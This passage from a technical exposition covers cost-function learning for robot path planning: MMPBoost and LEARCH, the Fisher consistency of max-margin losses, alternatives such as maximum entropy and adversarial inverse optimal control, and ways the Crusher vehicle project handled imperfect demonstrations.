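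3. Label the original features of every square on the planned path +1 and those of every square on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier or regressor to predict these labels.
5. Apply it to every square of every map, and add its output as a new feature.

The labels mark where the cost should rise or fall. If both paths cross the same kind of ground, the labels cancel. If the planned path cuts through woods while the expert stays on a track, the classifier learns to distinguish woods from track, and the next linear fit can weight that distinction.

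Ratliff and colleagues tested this on overhead photographs with almost no useful features: the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best linear cost was nearly uniform, so the planner produced a straight path. MMPBoost used small regression trees with ten leaves, and its first new feature was roughly a road detector. It even did better than linear MMP with features engineers had designed for these images, though the evidence for this is one held-out region and a graph.

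They also trained a local obstacle-avoidance system on 301 examples of a person driving remotely, each covering the next ten metres of the path. After a few rounds, its average loss was lower than that of a cost system engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. But the comparison seems to use the same 301 examples that trained the system, which favours the learned costs.

The most detailed figures come from legged robots, where MMPBoost learned a cost map to guide a slow footstep planner, as in the 2007 experiment. The map provided the heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost, for the planner's A* search. The table shows the average factor by which this heuristic reduced the number of nodes visited, compared with two others.

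| Robot and search | Fewer nodes than with straight-line distance | Fewer nodes than with a hand-tuned map |
|---|---|---|
| Biped, plain heuristic | 123 times | 20 times |
| Biped, heuristic multiplied by about 2.5 | 10.6 times | 11.3 times |
| Biped, search guided by the heuristic alone | 273 times | 6.4 times |
| Quadruped, heuristic multiplied by about 2.5 | 2.2 times | 3.5 times |

In all eight comparisons the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few very large gains probably account for much of the average. With the multiplied heuristic, a common setting, planning was faster but the biped's plans were worse than the straight-line heuristic's by about ten footsteps on average.

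*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises the classifiers for considering only the demonstrated path and the current best path, instead of the whole map. MMPBoost does learn about other places when later plans pass through them. But if no plan enters a region, its cost comes only from what the classifier predicts from other places, which matters most when the planner searches poorly.

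### LEARCH: keeping costs positive

MMPBoost keeps costs positive for A* by running linear MMP inside every round. Ratliff and colleagues later found this harder to implement and slower to converge than LEARCH ("learning to search"), which stores the logarithm of the cost. LEARCH starts with a log-cost of zero everywhere, so every square costs 1. In each round, it subtracts the loss, plans, labels the squares as before and fits a regressor h to the labels. The log-cost s becomes s + αh, where α is the step size, and the new cost is eˢ.

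The exponential is always positive, so no projection is necessary. It also gives the costs a much wider range. Ten steps of 0.5 upwards take a cost of 1 to about 148, and ten steps downwards take it to about 0.007. The same steps added to the cost itself would give 6 and −4. Ratliff and colleagues consider this natural for robots, which need to tell apart easy ground, rough ground and a cliff. (Subtracting the loss can still make a square's cost negative during training, so A* may need a floor on the augmented costs.)

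With linear regression as the regressor, the final cost is e^(w·f), where f is the square's feature vector. Like MMP, this version has one weight per feature. The regression also corrects for the features' units. Multiplying a feature by ten divides the change in its weight by ten, so its effect on the cost stays the same.

On overhead images with only smoothed greyscale features, log-linear LEARCH reached a much lower objective within 20 rounds than linear MMP did in 300. After six rounds, it reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region where linear MMP again produced a straight path. Part of this advantage comes from LEARCH's wider range of costs rather than from faster optimisation, since the two methods searched different sets of cost functions.

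### What remains convex

For a general cost function c, the slack of a demonstration is the sum of c over its squares, minus the lowest augmented total of any route. The demonstration's sum and the augmented total of each fixed route are linear in the costs of the squares, so the slack is still convex in c. This means that if we average two cost functions square by square, the slack of the average is at most the average of their slacks.

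The objective is not convex in the log-costs. Suppose the demonstration is one square with a cost of 1, and its only rival is one square with a loss of 1. The slack is then 2 minus the rival's cost, or zero if that is negative. Rival costs of 0.05 and 2 give slacks of 1.95 and 0, which average 0.975. Averaging the two log-costs gives a rival cost of about 0.32 and a slack of 1.68, whereas convexity would require a slack of at most 0.975. Log-linear LEARCH therefore has a non-convex objective in its parameters, although it has as few of them as linear MMP.

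Fitting a regressor weakens the guarantee further. The exact gradient in function space is a set of spikes, one at each feature vector on either path, and gives no information about other feature vectors. The regressor approximates this gradient by spreading the spikes over the rest of the space. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a small enough exponential update lowers the objective if it follows the exact gradient. (This can fail at a kink, as it can for ordinary subgradients.) They don't prove this for the fitted regressor, and they leave open when LEARCH should do better than its competitors. LEARCH also has no counterpart to MMP's guarantee of linear convergence to a region around the minimum.

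If the planner is exact, the slack is still at least the loss for any cost function, because the proof uses only the fact that the planned route has the lowest cost. A deep network with a small average slack therefore has a small average loss on its training maps, even if its optimiser is stuck in a local minimum.

The update for a deep network is simple. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives it for any reward r with parameters θ:

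Σ (demonstrated visits − planned visits) × ∇r(s, a),

where the sum runs over state-action pairs, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the planned route on the loss-augmented map. Backpropagation calculates ∇r, so the difference between the paths trains the whole network at once instead of adding a regressor each round. For a linear reward, ∇r is just the feature vector and the formula becomes MMP's own update, without the penalty on the weights.

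### Footsteps and grasps

Two other systems use small neural networks but avoid approximate planning. In *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa trained one to choose the next foothold for a four-legged robot and the other to choose a grasp for a three-fingered hand. The first chooses among 961 footholds and the second among 2,496 grasps, few enough to score every option, so the search is exact.

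The foothold system learned from a person steering the robot by remote control. It copied the operator's habit of stepping into cracks in the terrain, and on flat ground it took steps within the robot's reach. For grasping, a person chose 27 good grasps of toy-like animal models in simulation, and the researchers tested the method on each one after training it on the other 26. Most of the predictions in the published pictures look sensible, but some grasps were unstable. In one case the hand grasped a shark by its fins. A person would avoid this because fins bend, but the features described only shape.

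Neither experiment reports an accuracy figure, so they show little more than that small networks can work with the margin objective. The shark example illustrates that a nonlinear function of the features can't supply information that the features lack.

### Fitting the expert's mistakes

A linear reward often can't make a bad demonstration look optimal, and the remaining slack is a sign that something is wrong. A more expressive reward may be able to. Suppose a walker crosses a field by a detour of 14 squares when the direct route takes 12. By chance, the vegetation readings on the detour all lie between 0.41 and 0.43, while those on the direct route all lie outside that band, some above and some below. A linear cost can't single out the band, but a tree with two splits can. If the tree gives squares in the band a cost of 0.5 and all others a cost of 1, the detour costs 7 and the direct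 route costs 12. The detour now looks optimal, and on every new map the planner will accept longer routes to pass through squares with readings in that band.

LEARCH has no penalty on large costs, so Ratliff and colleagues rely on early stopping. If each regressor's output lies between −1 and 1 and the step size is 0.1, the highest cost of any square can be at most about 55 times the lowest after 20 rounds. After 100 rounds, the limit is nearly 500 million times. The number of rounds therefore controls regularization, as λ does in MMP, and can be chosen using held-out paths.

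The choice of regressor also matters. In their navigation study, Ratliff and colleagues compared linear regressors, neural networks, regression trees and a hybrid. The nonlinear regressors often did better on the training paths but worse on the validation paths. The hybrid did best overall. It uses linear regressors until they stop making progress, then fits one small tree and adds its output as a feature that later linear rounds can weight. This produces a mostly linear cost with a few special cases, similar to the costs the engineers had tended to write by hand.

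Held-out paths can be used to detect overfitting to the detour across the field only if the detour was a one-off. The band of readings is irrelevant on another map, so a cost function that favours it will do worse there. But if the same person drew the validation paths and always keeps too far from bushes, a cost function that reproduces this habit will score better on validation, and early stopping will select it.

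## Demonstrators who vary at random

Some walkers vary their route with the weather or their mood. Neither appears in the features, so their choices seem random to anyone who has only the map. With enough recordings we could estimate the probability of each route and work out the best prediction. Minimising the structured hinge objective doesn't always give that prediction, even with unlimited data, an exact planner and an optimiser that reaches the minimum.

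### A favourite without a majority

Suppose a walker can cross a valley by the river, over the hill or through the market. Each route has its own feature, so its score (total reward) can take any value, and predicting the wrong route incurs a loss of 1. The walker takes the river route on 40 per cent of mornings and each of the others on 30 per cent. The best prediction is the river route, which is wrong 60 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for either of the others.

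If all the scores are equal, every demonstration has a slack of 1. Now raise the river's score by s, where s is at most 1. On river mornings the slack falls to 1 − s. On the other mornings the river becomes the strongest rival and the slack rises to 1 + s. The expected hinge is then

0.4(1 − s) + 0.6(1 + s) = 1 + 0.2s.

Any preference for the river increases the objective, so minimizing it gives equal scores and the preference is lost. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same sum is 1 − 0.2s, which is smallest at s = 1, and the planner chooses the river.

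No other scores give a lower average slack in the first case. Ten typical mornings (four river, three hill, three market) can be paired so that the two routes in each pair differ. Each route is a rival to its partner, so one slack is at least 1 plus the difference between their scores, and the other is at least 1 minus that difference. The two slacks add up to at least 2, whatever the scores are, so the average slack can't fall below 1. If six of the ten mornings are river mornings, two of them have no partner and their slack can be zero, which lowers the limit on the average to 0.8.

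The loss in accuracy can be much larger than the difference between 60 and 70 per cent error. Suppose the walker takes the river route on 49 per cent of mornings and each of 51 other routes on 1 per cent. Giving every route the same score still minimises the objective. A planner that breaks ties at random is right about 2 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing the river would be right 49 per cent of the time.

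A training objective is Fisher consistent if minimising it on unlimited data, with an unrestricted model, always yields the best possible predictions. The 40 per cent example shows that the hinge objective is not. This has nothing to do with the optimiser, which can converge exactly as its theorem promises, to scores that express no preference. (It is the zero-weight condition again, with one feature per route.)

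### Majorities and multiclass hinge losses

The valley is an ordinary classification problem with three classes, and Crammer and Singer proposed its hinge for such problems in 2001. *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) reviewed several such extensions of the support vector machine. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) restates the result that this hinge is consistent only if some class always has a probability of at least a half. With two classes, one always does, so the ordinary support vector machine avoids the problem.

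Liu proposed repairing the inconsistent losses by either adding bounds as constraints or truncating the hinge so that it stops growing. Capping the slack at 1 works in the valley. The hill and market mornings then each contribute a loss of 1 however high the river's score is, and the expected hinge becomes 1 − 0.4s. But the capped objective is no longer convex. Putting the hill ahead by 1 gives a local minimum of 0.7, and an optimiser that starts nearby will stay there instead of reaching the river's lower value of 0.6.

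Another repair, which keeps the objective convex, is to add up the violations of all the wrong classes instead of taking the largest. Lee, Lin and Wahba introduced a loss of this kind in 2004, and *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification* (Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel, 2016) describes it as the first multiclass margin loss known to be Fisher consistent. The sum is easy to compute with three classes, but on a map an ordinary planner can find only the largest violation, not the sum over all the routes.

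### Which losses avoid the problem

For some losses, training can find the best prediction even when the demonstrator takes no path a majority of the time. Suppose three parallel paths cross a slope, and the loss is the distance between them, which is 1 for neighbours and 2 for the lowest and highest. A walker takes the low path 40 per cent of the time, the middle one 20 per cent and the high one 40 per cent. The middle path is the best prediction, although it is the rarest, because its expected loss is 0.8 and that of either outer path is 1. If all three paths have equal scores, the expected hinge loss is 1.8. Scoring the middle path 1 higher than the others lowers this to 1.6, the minimum, so training correctly selects the middle path.

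Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove a necessary condition for the hinge to be consistent when there are more than two answers and the loss is symmetric and zero only for a perfect match. For any three answers, there must be an answer z that lies between every pair of them, meaning that the loss from one to the other equals the loss from the first to z plus the loss from z to the second. On the slope, z is the middle path. The valley has no such z because every pair of routes is equally far apart.

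The condition is necessary, but the paper leaves open whether it is also sufficient. It proves that the hinge is consistent for any distance along a tree, the simplest case being a line. For any other loss that is a true distance, the hinge is still consistent wherever one answer has a probability of at least a half. Squared distance fails because it is not a true distance, since the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while two steps of 1 add up to only 2.

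The maximum inside the hinge can be taken over mixtures of answers without changing its value. Their own fix restricts it to mixtures for which the demonstrated answer would be the best prediction. In the valley, the restricted objective falls from 0.67 when the scores are equal to 0.6 when the river's score is higher by 1. The restricted objective is consistent for the simple mismatch loss but not for every loss. For structured problems such as planning, they don't know whether the restricted maximum can be computed efficiently.

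### Whole paths and shared weights

The negative result applies directly to MMP. *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, by Chen, Monfort and colleagues, points out that a task with a single time step is just multiclass classification, so MMP is inconsistent even when the loss is the number of mismatched states. The valley example also fits within MMP. One indicator feature per route gives a linear model, and if the routes have ten squares each and share none, counting new squares only multiplies the losses by ten.

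On other maps the path loss helps. Suppose a path passes twenty forks, each with two branches of equal length that rejoin, and the walker takes their favourite branch at each fork 95 per cent of the time. They follow the whole favourite route on only 36 per cent of mornings. But the loss and the reward are both sums over squares, so if each branch has its own feature, the slack splits into twenty separate two-class hinges. The favourite branch has a majority in each, so MMP recovers the whole route. If one fork had three branches, taken with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, MMP would fail to recover the walker's preference there, but the other forks would be unaffected.

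The positive theorems carry over less directly. They assume a symmetric loss, but MMP's count of new squares is zero when the planner cuts a corner that the demonstrator went around, and positive when the roles are reversed. They also assume that scores can be chosen freely, whereas MMP uses the same weights across routes and maps.

When maps share the same route scores, the designer's choice of maps can determine whether MMP learns a preference. Suppose the hill or the market is closed on some maps, each equally often, and the walker divides their mornings between the river and the other open route in the usual proportion of four to three. The river has a majority on those maps, so raising its score lowers the expected hinge at a rate of 1/7. On the maps with three routes, raising its score increases the expected hinge at a rate of 1/5. MMP therefore learns to prefer the river only if more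 than seven maps in twelve have a closed route, even though the walker's tastes are the same on every map.

Restricting the model to linear scores does no harm when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* (Long and Servedio, 2013) proves that if some linear scores classify every example correctly, minimising the Crammer–Singer hinge loss drives the error to zero. The proof multiplies the correct scores by a large number until almost every example clears its margin. The average hinge loss is then close to zero, and the error can't exceed it. The same argument should hold for MMP when a walker always takes the single best route under a linear reward, because MMP's slack bounds its loss and its weights can grow in the same way if λ shrinks as the data grows.

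They also show that a Fisher consistent loss can do worse than an inconsistent one when the model is restricted. In a synthetic problem with ten classes and 100 inputs, where linear scores could classify perfectly, the inconsistent hinge reached 94.4 per cent accuracy on test data. A Fisher consistent loss that generalises one used in boosting reached 87.5 per cent, because minimising it requires fitting the probability of each class, which a linear model can't do here. Doğan and colleagues likewise found that machines with consistent losses can miss the right boundaries in low-dimensional feature spaces. MMP often has only a few features, so replacing its hinge with a consistent loss might not improve its routes.

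### Modelling the random choice

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives every route a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Training adjusts the weights to make the expected feature counts equal the demonstrated average. The resulting distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same expected feature counts, so it adds as little information as possible beyond the data. In the valley, the method puts the river's score ln(4/3), or about 0.29, above the others and reproduces the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

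Economists have long used the same formula, which they call the logit model. Rawat and Rust explain why it can describe a rational person's choices. A decision maker with a known reward has, in general, one best action in each state and no reason to randomise. But researchers see only part of what the person sees, so a fixed rule that depends on the hidden part looks random to them. The logit formula follows if the hidden part adds an independent shock, drawn from the extreme value distribution, to the value of each action. MMP makes no assumption of this kind about the demonstrator.

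Chen and colleagues object that the method requires a computationally demanding integration over all policies, whereas MMP needs only the best one, which a planner can find. They also describe a side effect of summing over routes. Suppose a walker can go round a loop any number of times before reaching the goal, with two equivalent ways round on each lap. If a lap costs C, the routes with i laps have a total weight of 2ⁱe^(−iC) relative to the direct route. The sum over all i is finite only if C is greater than ln 2, about 0.69. At C = 0.7, the model gives the direct route a probability of less than 1 per cent. The loop therefore restricts the learned costs even if no demonstrator went near it, and deleting it from the map can change them drastically.

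After training, an ordinary planner avoids the loop if it has any positive cost. But if a lap's loss is greater than its cost, a loss-augmented planner gains by repeating the loop, and only a limit on the number of steps or visits will stop it.

Fitting the probabilities doesn't by itself find the route with the lowest expected loss. On the slope, a fully flexible maximum entropy model gives the middle path the lowest score because the walker takes it least often. A planner using those scores chooses an outer path, with an expected loss of 1 instead of 0.8. To do better, the planner would also have to combine the fitted probabilities with the loss.

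### A game against the worst demonstrator

Adversarial inverse optimal control includes the loss from the start. Chen and colleagues set up a game in which a learner chooses a policy to minimise the expected loss, and an adversary chooses the demonstrator's policy to maximise it. The adversary's policy must match the demonstrated feature counts. With no features to match in the valley, the adversary would take each route a third of the time, and the learner's expected loss would be at least 2/3. With one feature per route, the adversary has to take the river with probability 0.4 and the other two routes with probability 0.3 each, so the learner does best by choosing the river, with an expected loss of 0.6.

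The proof of Fisher consistency generalises this example. If the features are rich enough, only the demonstrator's true policy satisfies the adversary's constraints, and the learner's best reply to it is the best possible prediction. Even with fewer features, if the adversary's set contains the true policy with probability at least 95 per cent, the expected loss on new behaviour exceeds the value of the game with probability at most 5 per cent.

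To handle the constraints, the algorithm adds a weighted sum of features to the adversary's payoff and adjusts the weights until the feature counts match. Listing every policy for both players is impossible, so it builds up the game in steps:

1. Start with a few deterministic policies for each player and solve that small game.
2. Use a planner to find each player's best reply to the other's current mixture.
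3. Add any reply that improves on the current mixture, and repeat until neither player can improve.

Finding each reply is an ordinary planning problem, so this method, like MMP, can use an existing planner. But it has to solve a whole game before each change to the weights, whereas MMP plans only once per demonstration. The running time depends on how many policies the final mixtures need. The learner usually ends up with a random mixture of policies.

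The first experiments used a simulated robot on a 9 by 9 grid, where each move succeeded with a probability of 0.7. The demonstrator planned optimally, but its costs included random noise that the seven features didn't capture, so its choices looked partly random to the learner. Chen and colleagues trained both their adversarial method and MMP on the distance between the learner's and demonstrator's positions. The adversarial method had a lower loss at every tested grid size, noise level and degree of randomness in the moves. It also did better when the learner had noisier moves than the demonstrator, or obstacles that the demonstrator didn't face. The amount of training data made little difference to either method, so a shortage of demonstrations probably doesn't explain the gap. The experiments don't separate the effect of MMP's inconsistency from other differences, such as the learner's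 freedom to mix policies.

The second test was to pan a camera during basketball games as a human operator had done. It used 46 recordings averaging 376 frames, half for training and half for testing, and measured the squared error in the camera's angle. The adversarial method had a lower error than three regression models. It also moved the camera more smoothly than two of them, whose predicted angles jumped about as the players moved. MMP's results were too poor to fit on the published charts, even when it was given the starting angle. Squared error is one of the losses that fail the condition of Nowak-Vila and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues don't explain MMP's poor results, and such a large gap may have other causes.

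### Searching for a low loss directly

A more direct approach is to try different weights, run the planner and measure how closely its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues (2015), in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, do this with Covariance Matrix Adaptation, which samples candidate weights from a distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. In the valley, any weights that lead the planner to the river have a measured loss of 0.6, and all others have 0.7. With unlimited data, the search would therefore favour the right answer even without a majority of the demonstrations.

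Ratliff, the first author of MMP, helped design the method for systems such as humanoid robots, for which even giving a demonstration is difficult and recordings are often noisy or incomplete. The designer needs only a way to score how similar a planned motion is to the demonstration, and the score can ignore missing parts. The loss no longer has to be a sum that a planner can add to the reward. The experiments covered preferences about the shape of a motion and the combination of reaching with grasp quality. The method gives up the convexity that had motivated the hinge. The loss changes only when new weights change the route, so the search can stall or settle on a poor solution. Each candidate set of weights also needs its own run of the planner, and having more weights generally means trying more candidates.

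### Outdoing every demonstration

In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022), Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues instead have the learner try to beat every demonstration on every cost feature at once. If one route is no worse than another on any feature, it costs no more under any non-negative weights, so the demonstrators can care about different things and the learner doesn't need to know what those are.

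One route rarely beats all the others, so training minimises the subdominance, the amount by which the planned route falls short of doing so. For each feature it is

max(0, α × (planned route's count − demonstration's count) + 1),

where α is a learned slope for that feature. In the town with four routes, E takes five minutes and has a risk of 1. With both slopes at 1, E beats D (six minutes, risk 2) by exactly the margin on both features, so the subdominance is zero and D no longer influences the result. Under MMP, D's slack never fell below 2. Against C (three minutes, risk 4), E has a subdominance of 3, all of it from time. Bad demonstrations are easy to beat and soon drop out, while demonstrations that are good in some respect continue to count.

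In each round, the algorithm plans a route with the current weights, finds the demonstrations that the planned route doesn't beat by the margin, and increases the weights on the features where the route falls short. If 15 per cent of the training demonstrations remain in this group, the learned behaviour is guaranteed on average to match or beat at least 85 per cent of new demonstrations on every feature.

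The method assumes that the designer has listed all the relevant features and that less of each is always better. Its Fisher consistency is also of a different kind. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the method maximises the share of demonstrations it matches or beats, provided the learner can replace each feature by any strictly increasing function of itself. This result does not show that the method predicts what the demonstrator will do. In the valley, each route has only its own feature, so no route beats another and the method can learn little from comparing them.

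To test the method, the researchers recorded 20 people moving a computer cursor to a circular target, 300 times each, and trained it on 200 of the tasks. The features were the squared position, velocity and acceleration in two directions, summed over time. On the other 100 tasks, the learned movement was at least as good as 78 per cent of the human ones on every feature, which the paper calls "78% superhuman". Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning reached 50 per cent, and 72 per cent after the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data.

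The score favours the new method because subdominance training aims to maximise it, and the experiment didn't include MMP. The experiment shows how sensitive the maximum entropy method was to poor demonstrations, since removing the very worst produced the sharpest improvement. The subdominance method gradually worsened as it lost training data, and it fell behind once 70 per cent of the demonstrations were gone. When the researchers also removed the slowest movements from the test data, the subdominance method stayed ahead at every level of removal.

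### The case for needing only a planner

| Method | What it assumes | Work for each update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMP | a loss that adds up over the route | one plan per demonstration | one deterministic policy |
| Maximum entropy | route probabilities follow the logit formula | a sum over all routes | a probability for every route |
| Adversarial | features rich enough to pin down the demonstrator | a game that needs many plans | a mixture of policies |
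| Direct loss minimisation | a way to score similarity | plans for many candidate weights | weights for the planner |
| Subdominance | less of every feature is better | one plan, compared with the demonstrations | one trajectory per task |

MMP is the simplest method to implement. A team with a working path planner can add the loss to its cost map and start training, without a model of human error or a method for summing over routes. The trained planner produces a single route, which an engineer can inspect before the robot moves.

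Returning one deterministic policy is also not a handicap in itself. The expected loss of a mixture is the average of the losses of its routes, so at least one route does as well as the mixture. In the valley, a learner that copied the walker's proportions would be wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one that always took the river. The only difficulty is identifying the river as the right choice.

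This difficulty doesn't arise if the demonstrator always takes the same route and some weights make that route the single best one. Chen and colleagues note that in that case feature matching, MMP, maximum entropy and their own method all learn weights that make the demonstrated policy optimal. The extra effort of the alternatives is worth considering only when demonstrations vary, and a designer can check whether they do by asking the same person to cross the same map ten times.

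If the walker takes no route on a majority of mornings, a missing feature may be the reason. Suppose the walker takes the river route on dry mornings, the hill route on windy ones and the market route in the rain. Once the features include how well each route suits the weather, there is one demonstrated route for each kind of morning, and MMP can learn all three choices.

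## Repairing and ranking imperfect demonstrations

Slack allows training to continue when a demonstration is poor, but the demonstration still affects the learned weights. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had this problem with Crusher, an unmanned vehicle for crossing slopes, ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, trained its cost functions with LEARCH, the version of MMP that updates the logarithm of the cost, and made three changes to how training uses demonstrations. Other researchers changed the constraints instead, so that a good demonstration only has to score better than worse demonstrations, not better than every possible route.

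### Terrain seen only in part

Silver and colleagues trained two cost functions. The first converts satellite and aerial data into costs for a whole region, and its demonstrators drew paths on the images. The second converts camera and laser data into costs for the ground around the vehicle, and its demonstrators drove Crusher by remote control.

The original MMP assumes a complete map with fixed features, which doesn't fit the second case. The distance to the next waypoint is usually at least ten times the sensors' range, and the features of a rock change as the vehicle approaches it. The researchers therefore divide each drive into moments. At each moment, the demonstration is the rest of the drive, and the planner has only the sensor data available by then. The objective sums the slacks over all moments. Squares out of view have a fixed cost from another source, such as a prior map or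 a constant. They influence the planner's route but don't count towards the update. The slack is still convex in the cost function, because the fixed costs only add constants to the routes' totals.

Cutting up the drive creates a new kind of sub-optimal demonstration. Suppose the driver heads straight for the goal, discovers a dead end and turns back. The driver made no mistake, but the demonstration that starts at the first moment includes a detour caused by a dead end that is not yet on the map. The driver's plan at each moment would be a better demonstration, but recording it would be tedious and expensive.

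### Rebalancing the visit counts

As in the earlier grass example, a demonstration that is longer than necessary keeps lowering the cost of the ground it crosses. If the planner's route crosses 12 squares of uniform grass and the demonstration crosses 14, the original update raises the cost of grass by 12 and lowers it by 14.

The first repair divides each path's visits by their total before subtracting. The grass then gets 12/12 − 14/14 = 0 and its cost stays where it is. If the planner's route goes through 12 squares of woods instead, the update is +1 for woods and −1 for grass, so the learner still finds out that the driver prefers grass. (The pseudocode in the paper subtracts before dividing, which would leave a downward push in the first case. This only matters when squares have exactly the same features, which is rare with real sensors.)

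Rebalancing changes the update but leaves the objective and its convexity unchanged, and the method no longer minimises that objective. Silver and colleagues prove that the balanced and original updates point in broadly the same direction except when the two paths' visit counts are proportional, as they are on the grass. In that case, the balanced update is zero even though the original objective still has a slope. MMP's convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the rebalanced version.

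Rebalancing needs no extra information, and it seems to do little harm when the demonstrations are good. The balanced and original updates performed about equally well when a planner generated the training paths from a known cost function, but the balanced update did significantly better on held-out examples when an expert drew the paths.

### Replanning within a corridor

Small errors need a different repair. When a driver passes slightly too close to a tree, the algorithm learns to assign trees a low cost, even though a path a metre further away would have served just as well. Silver and colleagues therefore require only that the best route lies within a distance β of the recorded one. In each round, the planner finds the lowest-cost path inside this corridor, and the update uses that path instead of the demonstration.

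The slack is now the cost of the best path in the corridor minus the lowest loss-augmented cost of any route. It is still at least as large as the planner's loss, because the planner's route never costs more than the best path in the corridor. However, the objective is no longer convex. Suppose the corridor contains one route across a square of grass and another across a square of gravel, both with zero loss, and the only route outside it costs 2 and has a loss of 1. The slack is zero if grass costs 1 and gravel costs 3, or the other way round. Averaging these two cost functions makes both squares cost 2 and raises the slack to 1, whereas a convex function would be at most zero there.

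Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a single example can lead to a poor local minimum, but report that using many examples prevented this. In one case, two paths drawn too close to trees kept the cost of trees low, and replanning tripled that cost on average.

The designer has to know roughly how precise the demonstrations are, because a corridor that is too narrow keeps the driver's errors and one that is too wide can include hazards the driver was avoiding, such as a ditch. Narrow corridors lowered the loss on held-out paths for both overhead and onboard data, and wide ones raised it again. The effect on the onboard data was small, with losses between about 0.59 and 0.60 at every width. The designer can use held-out paths to choose the width.

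The corridor applies only to ground in view. Beyond that ground, the planner completes the demonstration using the robot's assumptions. A driver who remembers a bridge beyond the next hill may set off in a direction that seems suboptimal given what the robot has observed. This replanning removes part of the mismatch, even when the corridor has zero width.

### Filtering inconsistent moments

The third repair removes moments such as the approach to the dead end. Before the final training, the researchers train a separate cost function on each drive, using a more flexible model than the final one, and discard the moments whose slack is a statistical outlier. If even an overly flexible cost function can't explain a moment, the fault probably lies in the example rather than in the model.

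Discarding examples removes terms from the objective, so it doesn't affect convexity. In a test on one drive, filtering out about 10 per cent of the moments improved performance on the rest, as expected, and slightly improved it on separate validation data.

The filter relies on the driver being consistent for most of the drive. Like sorting whole demonstrations by slack, it can catch a brief lapse but not a habitual mistake. It may also remove correct driving that looks wrong only because the sensors missed something. Silver and colleagues argue that the learner could not have used those moments anyway, and suggest that an engineer check the discarded moments for signs of a missing capability.

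### Crusher's field trials

The first trials compared maps made from overhead data. Crusher drove the same course with a learned map and with one that engineers had built by classifying the terrain and choosing a cost for each class. The onboard perception system, which still used hand-tuned costs, scored the ground the vehicle crossed.

| Course and prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
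|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First course, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second course, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second course, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second course, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly further but incurred 23 per cent less cost on the first course and 15 per cent less on the second. The reduction in average cost was significant at the 5 per cent level. For a separate site of two square kilometres, an expert took 12 minutes to draw the example paths, compared with an hour to classify the terrain and tune the costs. The learned map also had a lower validation loss, at 0.43 against 0.56.

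The second set of trials tested each version of the onboard cost function on 295 stretches between waypoints, more than 150 kilometres in all. Engineers had adjusted the hand-tuned version for over three years, making 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters. The learned versions used about three kilometres of demonstrations, which took a few hours to collect.

| Onboard cost function | Average speed (m/s) | Changes of direction per metre | Motor current (A) | Safety stops per stretch |
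|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.107 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 7.11 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, examples adapted to it | 3.39 | 0.082 | 7.02 | 0.030 |

The global planner ignores the limits on how Crusher can turn, but the local planner, which steers the vehicle, respects them. Costs learned with the global planner were too low to keep the vehicle away from obstacles, and the rate of safety stops doubled. This supports the earlier advice to train with the planner that will run on board. For the last version, the researchers scored each route the local planner could produce by its average cost, using the costs learned with the global planner, plus a penalty for length. The lowest-scoring route replaced the original example. This version was faster than the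 hand-tuned one and put less strain on the motors. The two had similar rates of safety stops, but each rate is based on only about eight or nine stops, too few to reveal a modest difference.

These trials show that learned costs could match years of manual work, but only the offline tests measure what each repair contributed.

### Margins between ranks

Even when no demonstrator is optimal, someone may be able to rank them by skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) build a maximum-margin method that uses such rankings. They wrote the paper in 2011 and posted it almost unchanged in 2019, after a conference had rejected it. Castro warns in the preface that he would not submit it for review in that form.

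Expert demonstrations alone may not show which mistakes are worse. Suppose three roads leave a junction, one going home, one to a muddy lane and one over a cliff, and the expert always goes home. A reward of 1 for home and 0 for the other two fits this behavior perfectly, but it gives the muddy lane and the cliff the same value. Adding demonstrations from a worse driver who sometimes takes the lane, and a terrible one who goes over the cliff, would show that the cliff is worse.

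The method uses ordinal regression, which sorts examples into ordered categories. Each demonstrator has a vector of feature counts μ and a rank from 1 (worst) to k (best). For each pair of neighbouring ranks, the program places an upper edge aᵣ on the lower rank and a lower edge bᵣ on the higher one. It then solves

maximise Σᵣ (bᵣ − aᵣ) − C × (total slack)

subject to w·μ ≤ aᵣ + slack for each demonstrator in rank r, w·μ ≥ bᵣ − slack for each one in rank r + 1, aᵣ ≤ bᵣ ≤ aᵣ₊₁, and a length of at most 1 for w.

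This is a convex problem, and solving it requires no planning because the demonstrators are compared only with each other. MMP, by contrast, has to find the strongest competing route in every round.

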